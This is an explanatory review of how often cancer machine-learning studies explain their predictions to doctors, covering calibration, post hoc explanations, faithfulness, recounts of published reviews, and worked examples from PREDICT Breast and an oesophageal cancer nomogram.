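# Interpretability of machine-learning models in cancer care: why most studies do not explain their outputs to doctors

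## What a cancer model gives a doctor, and what explaining it means

Machine-learning models in cancer care are computer programs that find patterns in past patients' records, images and laboratory results and apply them to new patients. A model may estimate whether a lump is malignant or how likely a tumour is to come back after surgery, and it usually gives the result as a number, a class or a score. Interpretability research concerns whether a person can find out how the model arrived at that result. This matters in oncology because a doctor has to act on the result and answer for the action. Yet Banegas-Luna, Peña-García and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Interpretability of Machine Learning Predictions for Medical Applications*, concluded that researchers still rarely considered whether doctors could understand their models' predictions.

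### One patient and one number

In an invented example, a surgeon has removed a stage III tumour from the right side of a 64-year-old woman's colon. Stage III means that the cancer had reached nearby lymph nodes but no distant organ. A neural network converts her CT scan into numbers that summarise patterns in the image, most of which have no clinical name. A second model combines those numbers with her age, the cancer's stage, her blood results, and whether the tumour had grown along nerves (perineural invasion). It returns "0.37 risk of recurrence". In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies and described this pairing of an image network with a second model as a typical hybrid design.

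The figure 0.37 is a raw output, meaning the number, class or score a model returns before anyone adapts it for a reader. Her oncologist cannot tell from it what drove the prediction. It may reflect the nerve invasion, a blood value raised that week by an infection, or something in the scan caused more by the scanner than by the tumour.

The oncologist also cannot tell how reliable the number is, or even whether it is high, because that depends on the period it covers and where the tumour was. *Cumulative Incidence, Risk Factors, and Overall Survival of Disease Recurrence* reports recurrence within five years of surgery in 30.9% of patients with stage III colon cancer and 13.0% with stage II. *Disease recurrence after colorectal cancer surgery in the modern era* reports three-year rates for stage III of 31% for tumours on the right side of the colon, 24% on the left and 38% in the rectum.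 So 0.37 is a little above average for this patient. Over three years, it would be about one and a half times the average for a left-sided tumour and close to the average for a rectal one. In *Incidence of Recurrence and Time to Recurrence*, Nors, Iversen and colleagues (2023) followed 34,166 Danish patients who had surgery between 2004 and 2019 and found that the risk fell over those years, so a model trained on older cases may overstate the risk today.

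Chemotherapy after surgery is already standard for stage III colon cancer, and a risk of 0.37 does not show how much a stronger regimen would lower that risk. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model for predicting 5-Year postoperative recurrence risk*, built a real model of this kind for stage III colon cancer from 290 patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it on 125 at another. Two of its sixteen inputs are the chemotherapy regimen and the number of cycles. An oncologist planning treatment just after surgery does not yet know how many cycles the patient will complete, and would have to enter a guess.

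Wei and colleagues found that patients who received more cycles of treatment had fewer recurrences, and took this to mean that a full course reduces the risk. That may well be true, but the model cannot show it, because patients who relapse during treatment or are too frail to finish also receive fewer cycles. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that explanations of predictive models describe associations, not causes. They cite a risk model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications, when the lower risk was due to the aggressive care such patients typically receive.

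### What the models predict, and how they work

Recurrence is one of several tasks. The examples below all come from the survey by Banegas-Luna and colleagues.

| Task | Example | Raw output |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Skin cancer, from 13 items in a medical record | A risk score |
| Diagnosis | Ovarian tumours on ultrasound | Benign or malignant |
| Recurrence | Breast cancer within five years of treatment | Returns or does not |
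| Progression | Mutations in bowel and lung tumours | A number of mutations |
| Dose and drug choice | Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer | A dose for each part of the treated volume |
| Treatment response | Bowel cancer under the drug combination FOLFOX | Responds or does not |
| Survival | Brain tumours, from images | One of four survival groups |

A handful of model families do most of this work:

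- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
- A decision tree sorts patients by a sequence of questions and gives each final group a prediction.
- Random forests average the predictions of many trees. Gradient boosting, a relative, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.
- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates two classes of patients.
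- The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the past patients most similar to the new one and returns their commonest outcome.
- A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with probability tables, that updates the chance of an outcome as findings come in.
- Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights, which can number in the millions, and a single weight seldom has a clinical meaning.
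- A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies learned filters across an image to classify it, outline something in it or produce another image.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Researchers judge a model's reliability over groups of patients, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the predicted event, such as a relapse, above those who do not. Suppose a model scores five patients, and the cancer returns in the two who scored 0.60 and 0.37 but not in the three who scored 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each patient who relapsed with each who did not makes six pairs, and the patient who relapsed has the higher score in all but one of them (0.37 against 0.45). The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC (area under the curve), is the share of pairs in the right order, here five sixths or 0.83. An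 AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. If a hundred patients receive a score of 0.37 and only 20 relapse, the score is badly wrong, however well the model ranks them. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX, a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but women at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

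Milder errors can also change who gets treated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

Calibration often fails when a model moves to a new hospital with different patients. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the cancer came back in 104 of the 290 patients used for training (36%) and 63 of the 125 used for testing (50%). The best model had a good AUC in the second hospital, 0.845. But Wei and colleagues report only AUC, accuracy and similar classification scores, which don't show whether the cancer returns in 37% of patients with a predicted risk of 37%. The test group was also small for measuring calibration precisely, since a common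 suggestion is to include at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, a doctor couldn't determine from a predicted risk of 37% whether a particular patient's cancer would return.

### Adapting, reading and explaining

Researchers who try to make a model more useful to doctors may do any of three different things, and their papers often don't distinguish between them.

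An adapted output is a raw output reworked for clinical use, for example as a risk group, a points score, a chart or a sentence. It need not reveal how the model works. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes Histotype Px Colorectal, a product in which two sets of five networks examine digital slides of a bowel tumour at different magnifications. The software turns their probabilities into a low, intermediate or high risk class. A class is easier to act on than a probability, but it does not show which features of the tissue the networks responded to.

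Another is to use an inherently interpretable model, meaning one whose structure a person can read and follow. Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, trained a small decision tree on samples from breast masses, with each cell feature scored from 1 to 10. The entire model is one rule, which calls a mass malignant only if two features, "bare nuclei" and cell size, both score 2 or more. The output is only the word "malignant" or "benign", with no adaptation for the clinic, but a person can follow the model's reasoning without any additional method.

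The remaining option is to keep an opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. Wei and colleagues did this. Their best model was a random forest, which nobody can follow by eye, and they used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to its output, which remained a probability. They also supplied a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points and reads off a risk, but it represents their logistic regression, not the forest. The two models' AUCs, 0.823 and 0.845, did not differ significantly, so the readable model may perform as well or nearly as well.

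Explaining a prediction does not correct it. If a model predicts a risk of 0.37 when the true risk is 0.20, a post hoc method will still attribute the 0.37 to the model's inputs.

### The whole model and the single prediction

A person may want to understand how a model behaves in general or why it gave one patient a particular result. Banegas-Luna and colleagues call these model interpretability and inference interpretability; others call them global and local interpretability. Across all the patients in the study by Wei and colleagues, perineural invasion (tumour growth around or into nerves) had the most influence on the forest's predictions, followed by fibrinogen, a clotting protein. This ranking is global, so it cannot explain the score of a patient who had no perineural invasion.

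The usual tool for explaining one patient's prediction is feature attribution, a post hoc explanation that assigns each input a contribution to that prediction. For the invented patient, again with invented figures, it might start from an average risk of 0.31, add 0.10 for nerve invasion and 0.03 for fibrinogen, and subtract 0.07 for planned chemotherapy, which gives 0.37. For images, the counterpart is often a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that a method identifies as influencing the output.

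Some models let a doctor understand a single prediction but not how the model works overall. Lu and colleagues show a k-nearest-neighbours model that classified a breast mass as benign because four of the seven most similar past masses were benign. A doctor can inspect all seven and judge whether the comparison is fair, but they don't show which features matter most across all predictions, or whether each feature makes a benign result more or less likely.

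### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince an expert and still be wrong about the model. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to an expert. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on the decision. Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about language software, but the argument carries over to medicine.

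Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a case that shows why. A network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to particular hospitals instead of on diseased lung. A faithful heat map would have highlighted those marks and given a radiologist an obvious reason to distrust the network, while one that highlighted the lung would have looked right and hidden the fault.

Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, although every highlight misreports what the model used. Researchers test faithfulness, for instance, by deleting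 the inputs an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Such tests rest on differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

HistoNav, a recent bowel cancer model (Xu, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2026), sorts patients into three risk groups from tumour slides and supplies heat maps so that pathologists can see which tissue mattered. The heat maps come from a second network, trained alongside the one that assigns the risk group, and show which regions this second network scores as dangerous. Even if the two networks agreed on every patient, they might rely on different tissue, so the heat maps may not show what determined the risk group.

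Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking like any other. If the second model in the invented patient's case were a logistic regression, the oncologist could read every weight in it, but this would explain very little because many of the weights would apply to unnamed numbers from the scan.

### Words without fixed meanings

"Interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" have no agreed definitions, and authors contradict one another. Fotopoulos and colleagues call a linear model interpretable because its weights can be read, and define explainability as a system's ability to generate reasons for its outputs. Lu and colleagues count describing a model's weights as explainability, and reserve interpretability for understanding the reasoning behind a prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues use interpretability for the model's overall logic and explainability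 for the individual result. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably.

Authors also use "transparent" inconsistently. Fotopoulos and colleagues found it applied both to shallow decision trees and to deep networks with heat maps added afterwards. They themselves list support vector machines and random forests as examples of a "transparent learner", but Lu and colleagues say support vector machines can be practically impossible to explain fully without an added method.

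From here on, an "inherently interpretable" model is one that a person can read directly, a "post hoc explanation" is anything a separate method supplies after training, and an "adapted output" is a change to the form of the result. "Explainable" and "transparent" appear only where an author or a law uses them. Wei and colleagues call their random forest "interpretable" in the title of their paper, but under these definitions it is an opaque model with a post hoc explanation.

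## How often cancer studies explain their outputs

Nobody has counted how many of all published cancer models come with an explanation, but a handful of reviews have checked samples of papers, each using its own definition. Banegas-Luna and colleagues recorded whether each paper in their 2021 survey considered how non-experts would interpret the results. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, checked among other things whether a reader could apply the published model to a new patient. Fotopoulos and colleagues sorted imaging studies by the kind of explanation they offered. The results range from about 6% to 34%, largely because the reviewers counted different things.

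| Review | Who was counted | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banegas-Luna and colleagues | 67 table entries on all kinds of cancer task, from papers of 1992 to 2020 | The paper considers interpretation by non-experts | 23 (34%) |
| Dhiman and colleagues | 62 papers from 2019 that predict patients' outcomes without imaging | The paper gives enough information to apply the model | 10 (16%) |
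| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 imaging papers from 2017 to 2024, all with a focus on explainability | The model is inherently interpretable | 21 (5.7%) |

### A recount of the 2021 survey

The survey's best-known claim on this point concerns drug doses and drug combinations. Banegas-Luna and colleagues write that "very few of the works" in that area adapt their output for doctors or use easily readable models such as decision trees and Bayesian networks. They point to a table of papers as their evidence. The survey has six such tables, each covering one clinical task, and each has a column, "Exp?", for whether the paper considers the interpretability of its results by non-experts. Banegas-Luna and colleagues give no totals for the column. Counting each paper once per table produces these:

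| Task | Papers listed | Marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and diagnosis | 12 | 3 |
| Recurrence | 8 | 6 |
| Progression | 6 | 1 |
| Drug doses and combinations | 11 | 5 |
| Treatment outcome | 19 | 2 |
| Survival | 11 | 6 |
| All tasks | 67 | 23 |

Of the other 44 entries, 43 are marked "no" and one, on radiotherapy doses for prostate cancer, is marked "unknown". The overall share of "yes" entries is about a third, but it varies widely between tasks. Most of the recurrence papers and just over half of the survival papers are marked "yes". Treatment outcome is the largest group and has one of the lowest shares. Without it, the overall share would be 21 of 48, or 44%.

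The result for drug doses and combinations is odd. Five of the 11 entries are marked "yes", which is more than "very few", yet this is the table that Banegas-Luna and colleagues cite. This may be partly because their sentence requires more than the column does. A paper can consider non-expert readers without adapting its output or using a readable model, and none of the 11 entries lists a decision tree or a Bayesian network.

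Some of the five did adapt their output. SEABED, a platform that finds groups of patients likely to respond to different drugs, draws the groups as a tree and colours each one by its sensitivity to drug A, drug B, both or neither. EON, also marked "yes", has a graphical interface that people without advanced computer skills can use. But it dates from 1996 and is software for building treatment protocols, so it is a doubtful example of a machine-learning model that explains its predictions. The survey gives no reason for marking the other three "yes", including a neural network that predicts how well pairs of drugs work together. "Very few" may be a fair description of adapted outputs and readable models, but the table is not detailed enough to confirm it.

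Two of the "no" marks are just as doubtful. They belong to general computer-vision papers in which researchers trained networks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and had no reason to think about doctors. Leaving out these two papers would raise the result for drug doses and combinations to five of nine.

In the same table, none of the six papers that used images is marked "yes". The five marked "yes" used numbers, text, medical records, or data on drug compounds and cell lines. Across all six tables, 3 of the 15 entries that used images have a "yes", compared with 20 of the other 52. These counts fit poorly with the survey's remark, in the same passage, that image processing with CNNs makes some models easier to understand than raw numbers.

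#### How far to trust the marks

Two bowel cancer papers appear in the survey twice with opposite marks. One predicts which patients will respond to the drug combination FOLFOX, using 50 training samples, and the other predicts recurrence after surgery for stage IV cancer, using 800. Both are marked "yes" in the table on recurrence and "no" in the table on treatment outcome, and the journal's reference numbers confirm that they are the same papers. The marks might differ because each table concerns a different task, but Banegas-Luna and colleagues do not say so, and a mistake seems more likely.

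A third paper, on breast cancer, also appears in two tables, with a "no" both times, so the 67 entries cite 64 different papers. Of these, 21 have only "yes" marks and two have one of each. The share marked "yes" is therefore 33% without the two mixed papers and 36% with them. Counting every table row separately, including several rows for different models in one paper, gives 23 of 72, or 32%. The share is about a third however the studies are counted.

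The count depends on the judgement behind each mark, and at least one mark looks wrong. In a study of bladder cancer, a decision tree sorted nearly 950 patients into three groups with different chances of survival. Banegas-Luna and colleagues cite this study to show that decision trees are intuitive and easy for doctors to interpret, but they mark it "no" in their table.

Even so, 11 of the 16 entries that include a decision tree or a Bayesian network among their methods have a "yes" (69%), compared with 12 of the other 51 (24%). Many of the 16 compared several methods, so the tree or network was not necessarily the model that the researchers recommended. The pattern still suggests that the column partly reflects whether a doctor could follow the work.

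The larger weakness is the sample. Banegas-Luna and colleagues set out to discuss cases that illustrate what machine learning can do at each stage of cancer care. They describe no search strategy or rules for including or excluding papers, and do not report having a second person check the marks. The papers span almost three decades. The one-third share in this collection cannot be taken as an estimate for cancer research as a whole, and the differences between tasks could easily come from the choice of papers.

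### Models built from patients' records

Dhiman and colleagues were much more systematic. They searched two medical databases for papers published between January 1 and September 5, 2019, and two people independently extracted the data from each eligible paper. Eligible papers developed a prognostic model, which predicts a patient's future outcome, using a method that their authors called machine learning. The reviewers excluded studies that used images, genetic data or molecular markers. Of 2,922 publications, 62 qualified, and these presented 152 models in total.

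The papers typically started from about 16 candidate inputs, such as age or tumour stage, most of which a doctor would recognise. Readable models are easiest to build from few, familiar inputs like these. Classification trees, a kind of decision tree, were the most common type of model, with 28 of the 152. Logistic regression came next with 27, followed by random forests with 23 and neural networks with 18. Classification trees, logistic regression and other kinds of regression, which a person can in principle read, made up 70 of the models, or 46%.

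The figure counts models that are readable "in principle", because the reviewers classified models by type and did not test whether anyone could follow them. A decision tree with hundreds of branches counts the same as one with three. The reviewers also counted logistic regression only if a paper's authors described it as machine learning, which excluded a great many ordinary regression models in cancer research. Including them would raise the share of readable models.

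The 28 trees show that researchers often build readable models, but not how often they recommend that doctors use them. Thirty-six of the 62 publications developed more than one model, and the simpler ones may have been included only for comparison. In a companion analysis of the same publications, the research team found that 30 papers named a best model. Of these, 28 chose it for its performance and only one for its simplicity (parsimony).

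#### From a readable model to a usable one

A doctor also needs access to the model. Here the two analyses of the 62 publications give three different figures, because they apply three different standards:

- 28 publications (45%) presented the model in some usable form or showed how to use it, for example with a formula, a tree, a calculator or computer code.
- 17 (27%) met a stricter reporting item, which required an explanation of how to use the model.
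- 10 (16%) gave enough information for someone else to apply the model to new patients.

Decision trees account for much of the highest figure. Of the 28 publications, 14 printed a decision tree and another two combined a tree with a points score or code. Six offered code or a web calculator, four a points score or nomogram, and two a complete regression formula. Readable models have a practical advantage, since a small tree fits on a page and needs no software.

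Sixteen publications printed a decision tree, but only ten publications of any kind gave enough information to apply their model. If the reviewers judged consistently, at least six of those that printed a tree did not give enough information to use it. The reviewers do not report what was missing in each case. A paper might, for instance, leave an input undefined, so that a doctor would not know how to answer the question at one of the branches.

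Forty of the 62 publications named healthcare providers among the intended users. Even if all ten usable models came from those 40 papers, three quarters of the papers did not give clinicians enough to make a prediction.

Five publications divided patients into risk groups, five offered a web calculator, and up to six provided a points score or nomogram. At most 16 publications, about a quarter of the sample, therefore adapted their outputs in these ways. The number is probably lower because some publications may have used more than one, although the reviewers may have missed other kinds of adaptation, such as a written summary.

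A prediction in a convenient format can still be unreliable. Dhiman and colleagues found that 47 publications reported discrimination but only 11 reported calibration, so doctors could not tell from most of them whether the predicted risks were accurate.

Neither analysis counted post hoc explanations. A paper that used a random forest and ranked its inputs by importance would count in these figures only as a random forest. The review therefore measures readable models and usable presentation quite well, but it cannot show how many of the 62 papers explained their results in other ways.

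### Imaging studies that set out to explain

Fotopoulos and colleagues did count post hoc explanations, and found them in almost all the studies they reviewed. Of the 371 studies, 305 (82.2%) used post hoc methods alone, 45 (12.1%) combined them with an inherently interpretable model, and 21 (5.7%) used inherently interpretable models alone.

These three figures add up to 100% because the reviewers included only studies that explained their models in some way, so none of the figures is a share of all cancer AI. The reviewers searched for terms such as "explainability", "interpretability" and "trust", and excluded papers that mentioned these ideas only superficially. When they read the full texts, they also excluded papers with no demonstrable explanation method. The 5.7% is the share of inherently interpretable models among radiology studies that focused on explanation.

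The share among all cancer imaging studies could be higher or lower. If, for example, one imaging study in five addressed explainability and none of the others used a readable model, the share would be about 1%. But some of the others might well have used a simple regression or a small decision tree without calling it interpretable, and the search would have missed them. The review also covers only radiology, such as CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography, and leaves out microscope slides and photographs of skin, two other major uses of image models in cancer.

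Of the 21 studies counted as using inherently interpretable models, nine used deep networks with a constrained structure, which a doctor could not read from end to end. For example, some networks of this kind report a lung nodule's shape or margin along with the diagnosis. A radiologist can check those findings, but not the calculations that produced them. The other 12 studies used more conventional approaches, such as sparse regression, explicit rules and rankings of named image features. Under a strict definition of "inherently interpretable", the share would be nearer 3%.

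Among the 305 post hoc studies, 163 used visual explanations such as heat maps and 111 scored the importance of individual inputs. Only seven gave explanations in words, and six explained predictions with examples. The rest used a simpler stand-in model or combined several methods. The explanations that imaging studies offer doctors are therefore nearly always coloured pictures or lists of scores, which the doctors still have to interpret.

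#### Whether anyone checked the explanations

Of the 371 studies, 193 (52%) reported validating their explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied mainly on experts or users, who typically judged whether an explanation looked reasonable. Another 74 used a mixture of methods, usually including expert opinion. Eight compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge, and ten used quantitative measures.

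Most of this evidence concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that the quantitative measures in the ten studies that used them mostly assessed the quality of the predictions, with figures such as the AUC, which do not measure whether an explanation is faithful. The share of studies that tested faithfulness directly must therefore be far below 52%, though the review does not give a figure.

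The reviewers also report that validation was more common for mammography (76.9%) and ultrasound (72.2%) than for CT (44.8%) and MRI (43.1%). However, no whole number of the 46 mammography studies comes to 76.9%, and the other three figures have the same problem. The percentages may come from a smaller subset or an earlier version of the sample, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

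#### Links to clinical software

Of the 371 studies, 45 (12.1%) reported linking their model, fully or partly, to a decision support system, which is software that presents advice to clinicians as they work. The share was 6.4% among studies published up to 2023 and 17% among those published in 2024. More of the 2024 studies (69 of 200) discussed integration as a possibility or a plan.

This is the review's closest measure of whether an explanation could reach a doctor, but it is imperfect. A study can show its explanations to radiologists in an experiment without connecting them to hospital software, and a prototype interface may count as partial integration even if no hospital uses it. Fotopoulos and colleagues conclude that few of the systems had reached clinical use.

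### What newer studies outside imaging add

The figures for patient records come from papers published in 2019, and practice has changed since then. Methods for scoring the importance of inputs have become easy to add to almost any model. The best recent count covered only 45 papers, which were the 15 newest in the medical database PubMed on each of cancer diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, published between February 2024 and January 2025. Reviewers found that 82% of them reported the most important inputs and how these related to the outcome.

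That figure is much higher than any in the older reviews, and it complicates the claim that cancer studies rarely explain their models' outputs. The sample includes some imaging studies, but about three quarters of the papers used conventional machine learning and only a quarter used deep learning. Random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, most often performed best, in eight papers each, but a person cannot read either kind of model. The high figure therefore probably reflects post hoc rankings more than a turn to simpler models.

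A ranking of inputs is also a fairly low standard, since a global ranking does not explain any one patient's score. The same reviewers found that 91% of the papers did not specify how much interaction or expertise a model would require of its user. These percentages are rough because the review covered only 45 papers, 27 of them from China. They do suggest that studies now routinely report which inputs matter but do not routinely prepare models for their users.

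In *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025) looked for cancer models that researchers had tested on separate patient data and assessed for clinical usefulness, for example by comparing doctors' performance with and without the model. They read 636 papers in full and kept 56, published between 2018 and 2022. The usefulness assessments involved 499 clinicians and 12 existing tools.

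The reviewers accepted only papers in highly ranked journals and excluded genetic studies, among other restrictions, so a paper could fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. The 9% figure therefore doesn't measure how many cancer models have proved useful. It also can't show how many studies explain their outputs, because the reviewers did not set out to count explanations and a model can be useful without one. CNNs were the most common type of model among the 56, which shows that researchers do sometimes test a model's usefulness to doctors when nobody can read the model itself.

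### Comparing counts with different denominators

Reviews can classify the same study very differently because they ask different questions. Suppose researchers train a random forest on blood results to predict which patients will relapse. They publish a chart of the most important inputs and a paragraph on what it might mean for oncologists, but no calculator or code. In the 2021 survey, the study would probably get a "yes". Dhiman and colleagues would record a random forest that nobody else can apply. Fotopoulos and colleagues would exclude the study because it contains no images. If the inputs came from CT scans, they would count it as post hoc.

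These percentages can't be meaningfully averaged because the reviews cover different years and kinds of data, and some count papers while others count table entries or models. Most importantly, only some reviews include studies that explained nothing. The 82.2% for post hoc methods in imaging describes how researchers explain a model once they have decided to, so it is compatible with the 34% in the 2021 survey, which measures how often they consider the reader at all.

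Readable models are more common where the data consist of a modest number of named measurements than where they consist of images, and this comparison holds up fairly well. Readable types made up 46% of the models in the 2019 papers on patient records, against 5.7% of the imaging studies. Part of that gap comes from method, since one team classified models by type and the other by how each study achieved interpretability. But the imaging review also reports that classical machine learning was the main approach in 67 of the 371 studies (18.1%). That category includes regression and trees as well as opaque random forests and support vector machines. Even if every one of those 67 studies used a readable model, the share would be well under half of that for patient records.

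There is less evidence on whether studies prepare their output for doctors, but in each sample that measured this, most did not. At most about a quarter of the 2019 papers offered risk groups, a points score, a nomogram or a calculator, and only 16% gave enough information to apply the model. In imaging, 12.1% of studies reported a link to decision support software, even though explanation was a focus of all of them. In the 2021 survey, about a third of entries considered non-expert readers, a weaker requirement than giving them something to use.

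The share of cancer studies that explain their outputs therefore depends on what counts as an explanation. The small sample from 2024 and early 2025 suggests that most new studies now at least rank the important inputs, but in the available counts only a minority of studies give doctors an explanation they can use for a particular patient.

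## Turning a predicted risk into something a doctor can use

Before choosing a chart or wording to present a model's predicted risks to doctors, someone has to check that the risks are right, state the period they cover, decide which values should change treatment, and estimate how uncertain the predictions are. PREDICT Breast, a public website for planning treatment after surgery for early breast cancer, illustrates each of these steps. A doctor enters details such as a woman's age, tumour size and number of affected lymph nodes. The site estimates her chance of survival and how much hormone therapy, chemotherapy and other treatments would increase it. The underlying model is a regression, which is simpler than most machine learning, but a neural network's output would need the same preparation.

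### Checking the risks first

Calibration comes first because any error in the predicted risk carries through to every later step. Version 2.2 of PREDICT drew on women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since then. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) compared it with a new version, 3.0. In one test, on 87,182 English women with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, version 2.2 predicted 3,527 deaths from breast cancer within five years and version 3.0 predicted 2,262. The actual number was 2,228. The two versions had AUCs of 0.857 and 0.861, so comparing discrimination alone would have shown almost no difference.

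The error was large enough to affect treatment. In another English region, version 2.2 classified 10,053 women as medium or high risk, which made them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 reclassified 3,821 of them (38%) as low risk.

Version 3.0 fits some groups of patients less well. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, tested versions 2.2 and 3.0 on Swedish women aged 40 or under. The average gap between predicted and observed five-year mortality was 5.1 percentage points with the older version and 0.7 with the newer one, but version 3.0 still overestimated the risk for women with a poor outlook. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* reports that version 3.0 underestimated five-year survival by 9.0% in patients over 75 in a Chinese cohort. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1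 and 2.2 for overall survival*, a Dutch study, also found weaknesses in that age group, for which version 2.2 tended to be more accurate.

### Period, threshold and uncertainty

Readers need to know which event a probability refers to and over what period, and they can easily lose track of both. *The Evaluation of a SEER-Based Nomogram in Predicting the Survival of Patients* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with oesophageal cancer, whose predicted probabilities are 9.4% at one year, 32.5% at three years and 43.2% at five. The caption describes the chart as predicting survival, but a patient's chance of still being alive cannot rise with time. The figures must be his chances of having died, so his chance of surviving five years is about 57%, not 43%.

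Risk groups are useful when each leads to a different action. Grootes and colleagues report that the Cambridge Breast Unit groups women by how much chemotherapy is expected to reduce their ten-year risk of dying from breast cancer. Doctors there usually advise against chemotherapy if the reduction is under 3 percentage points and recommend it if the reduction is over 5. In between, the advice depends more on other factors, including what the patient wants. Doctors can't apply these thresholds using only a predicted risk of recurrence, such as 0.37, because the thresholds refer to the benefit of chemotherapy.

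Grouping also discards information. Women with expected benefits of 2.9 and 3.1 points fall into different groups, despite a difference of only two women in every thousand, while those with 3.1 and 4.9 points fall into the same group. Showing the number beside the group avoids most of this loss and helps readers interpret the label. In the experiment reported in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw risks described only in words overestimated them compared with people who saw both words and numbers, especially when the risks were low.

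PREDICT can also show a range around each estimate, for example 57% to 63% around a survival figure of 60%. The range matters most when the expected benefit is only a few percentage points. It does not normally account for the whole model being out of date, so it would not have shown doctors that version 2.2 predicted too many deaths.

### A nomogram, worked through

A nomogram is a paper chart for calculating a regression model's prediction by hand. Each predictor has a line marked with points, and another line converts the patient's total points into a probability.

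*Nomogram for predicting pathologically complete response after neoadjuvant chemoradiotherapy for oesophageal cancer* (Toxopeus, Nieboer and colleagues, 2015) presents a chart built from data on 381 patients who had chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery. It predicts the chance of a pathologically complete response, which means that a pathologist finds no tumour left in the tissue the surgeon removes. This happened in 27.6% of the patients. Because the chart predicts a good outcome, a higher percentage is better.

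Halilaj, Oberije and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Repository and Online Calculator of Prediction Models*, worked out the equation behind the chart by measuring it. The intercept, which is the starting value for every patient, is −1.47. Each predictor then adds either nothing or a fixed amount:

| Predictor | Adds nothing | Adds to the sum | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour type | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.72 | 100 |
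| Grade (how abnormal the cells look) | 1 or 2 | 3 | 0.34 | 47 |
| Sex | Male | Female | 0.30 | 41 |
| T-stage (how deeply the tumour has grown) | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 0.61 | 85 |

A man with a grade 2, T-stage 3 adenocarcinoma scores zero on all four predictors, so his sum is −1.47. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−sum) converts this to a probability of 0.187, or about 19%. If his tumour were squamous and all else were the same, the sum would be −1.47 + 0.72 = −0.75, and his probability would be about 32%.

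On the chart, the largest coefficient is worth 100 points and the others are scaled in proportion, so each point adds about 0.0072 to the sum. The man with the squamous tumour therefore has 100 points. If his tumour were also at T-stage 2, he would have 185 points and a sum of −0.14, for a predicted probability of 46.5%. Halilaj and colleagues used this case as a check and read just over 45% from the original chart.

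The same number of points can raise the chance by different amounts. The 100 points for a squamous tumour raise it by about 13 percentage points for the man above, but by about 18, from 44.5% to 62.2%, for a woman with a grade 3, T-stage 2 tumour. The equation cannot give a value higher than 62.2%, and more than a third of patients with that value would still have some tumour left, so the model could not safely identify patients who can do without surgery. Its discrimination was also modest, at 0.64 on a scale equivalent to the AUC, and Toxopeus and colleagues wrote that it needed testing on other patients before doctors used it for individual decisions.

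#### Why the equation matters

Having the equation makes errors much easier to find. Halilaj and colleagues state that they multiplied the points by 0.307 to get the coefficients. With that multiplier, 100 points would add 30.7 to the sum and make a complete response practically certain. Their table and test case both fit a multiplier of 0.0072, so the coefficients are sound and the stated multiplier is wrong. A doctor with only the printed chart could not have made this comparison. Researchers also cannot recover the standard errors of the coefficients by measuring a chart, and they need them to calculate a range around the result.

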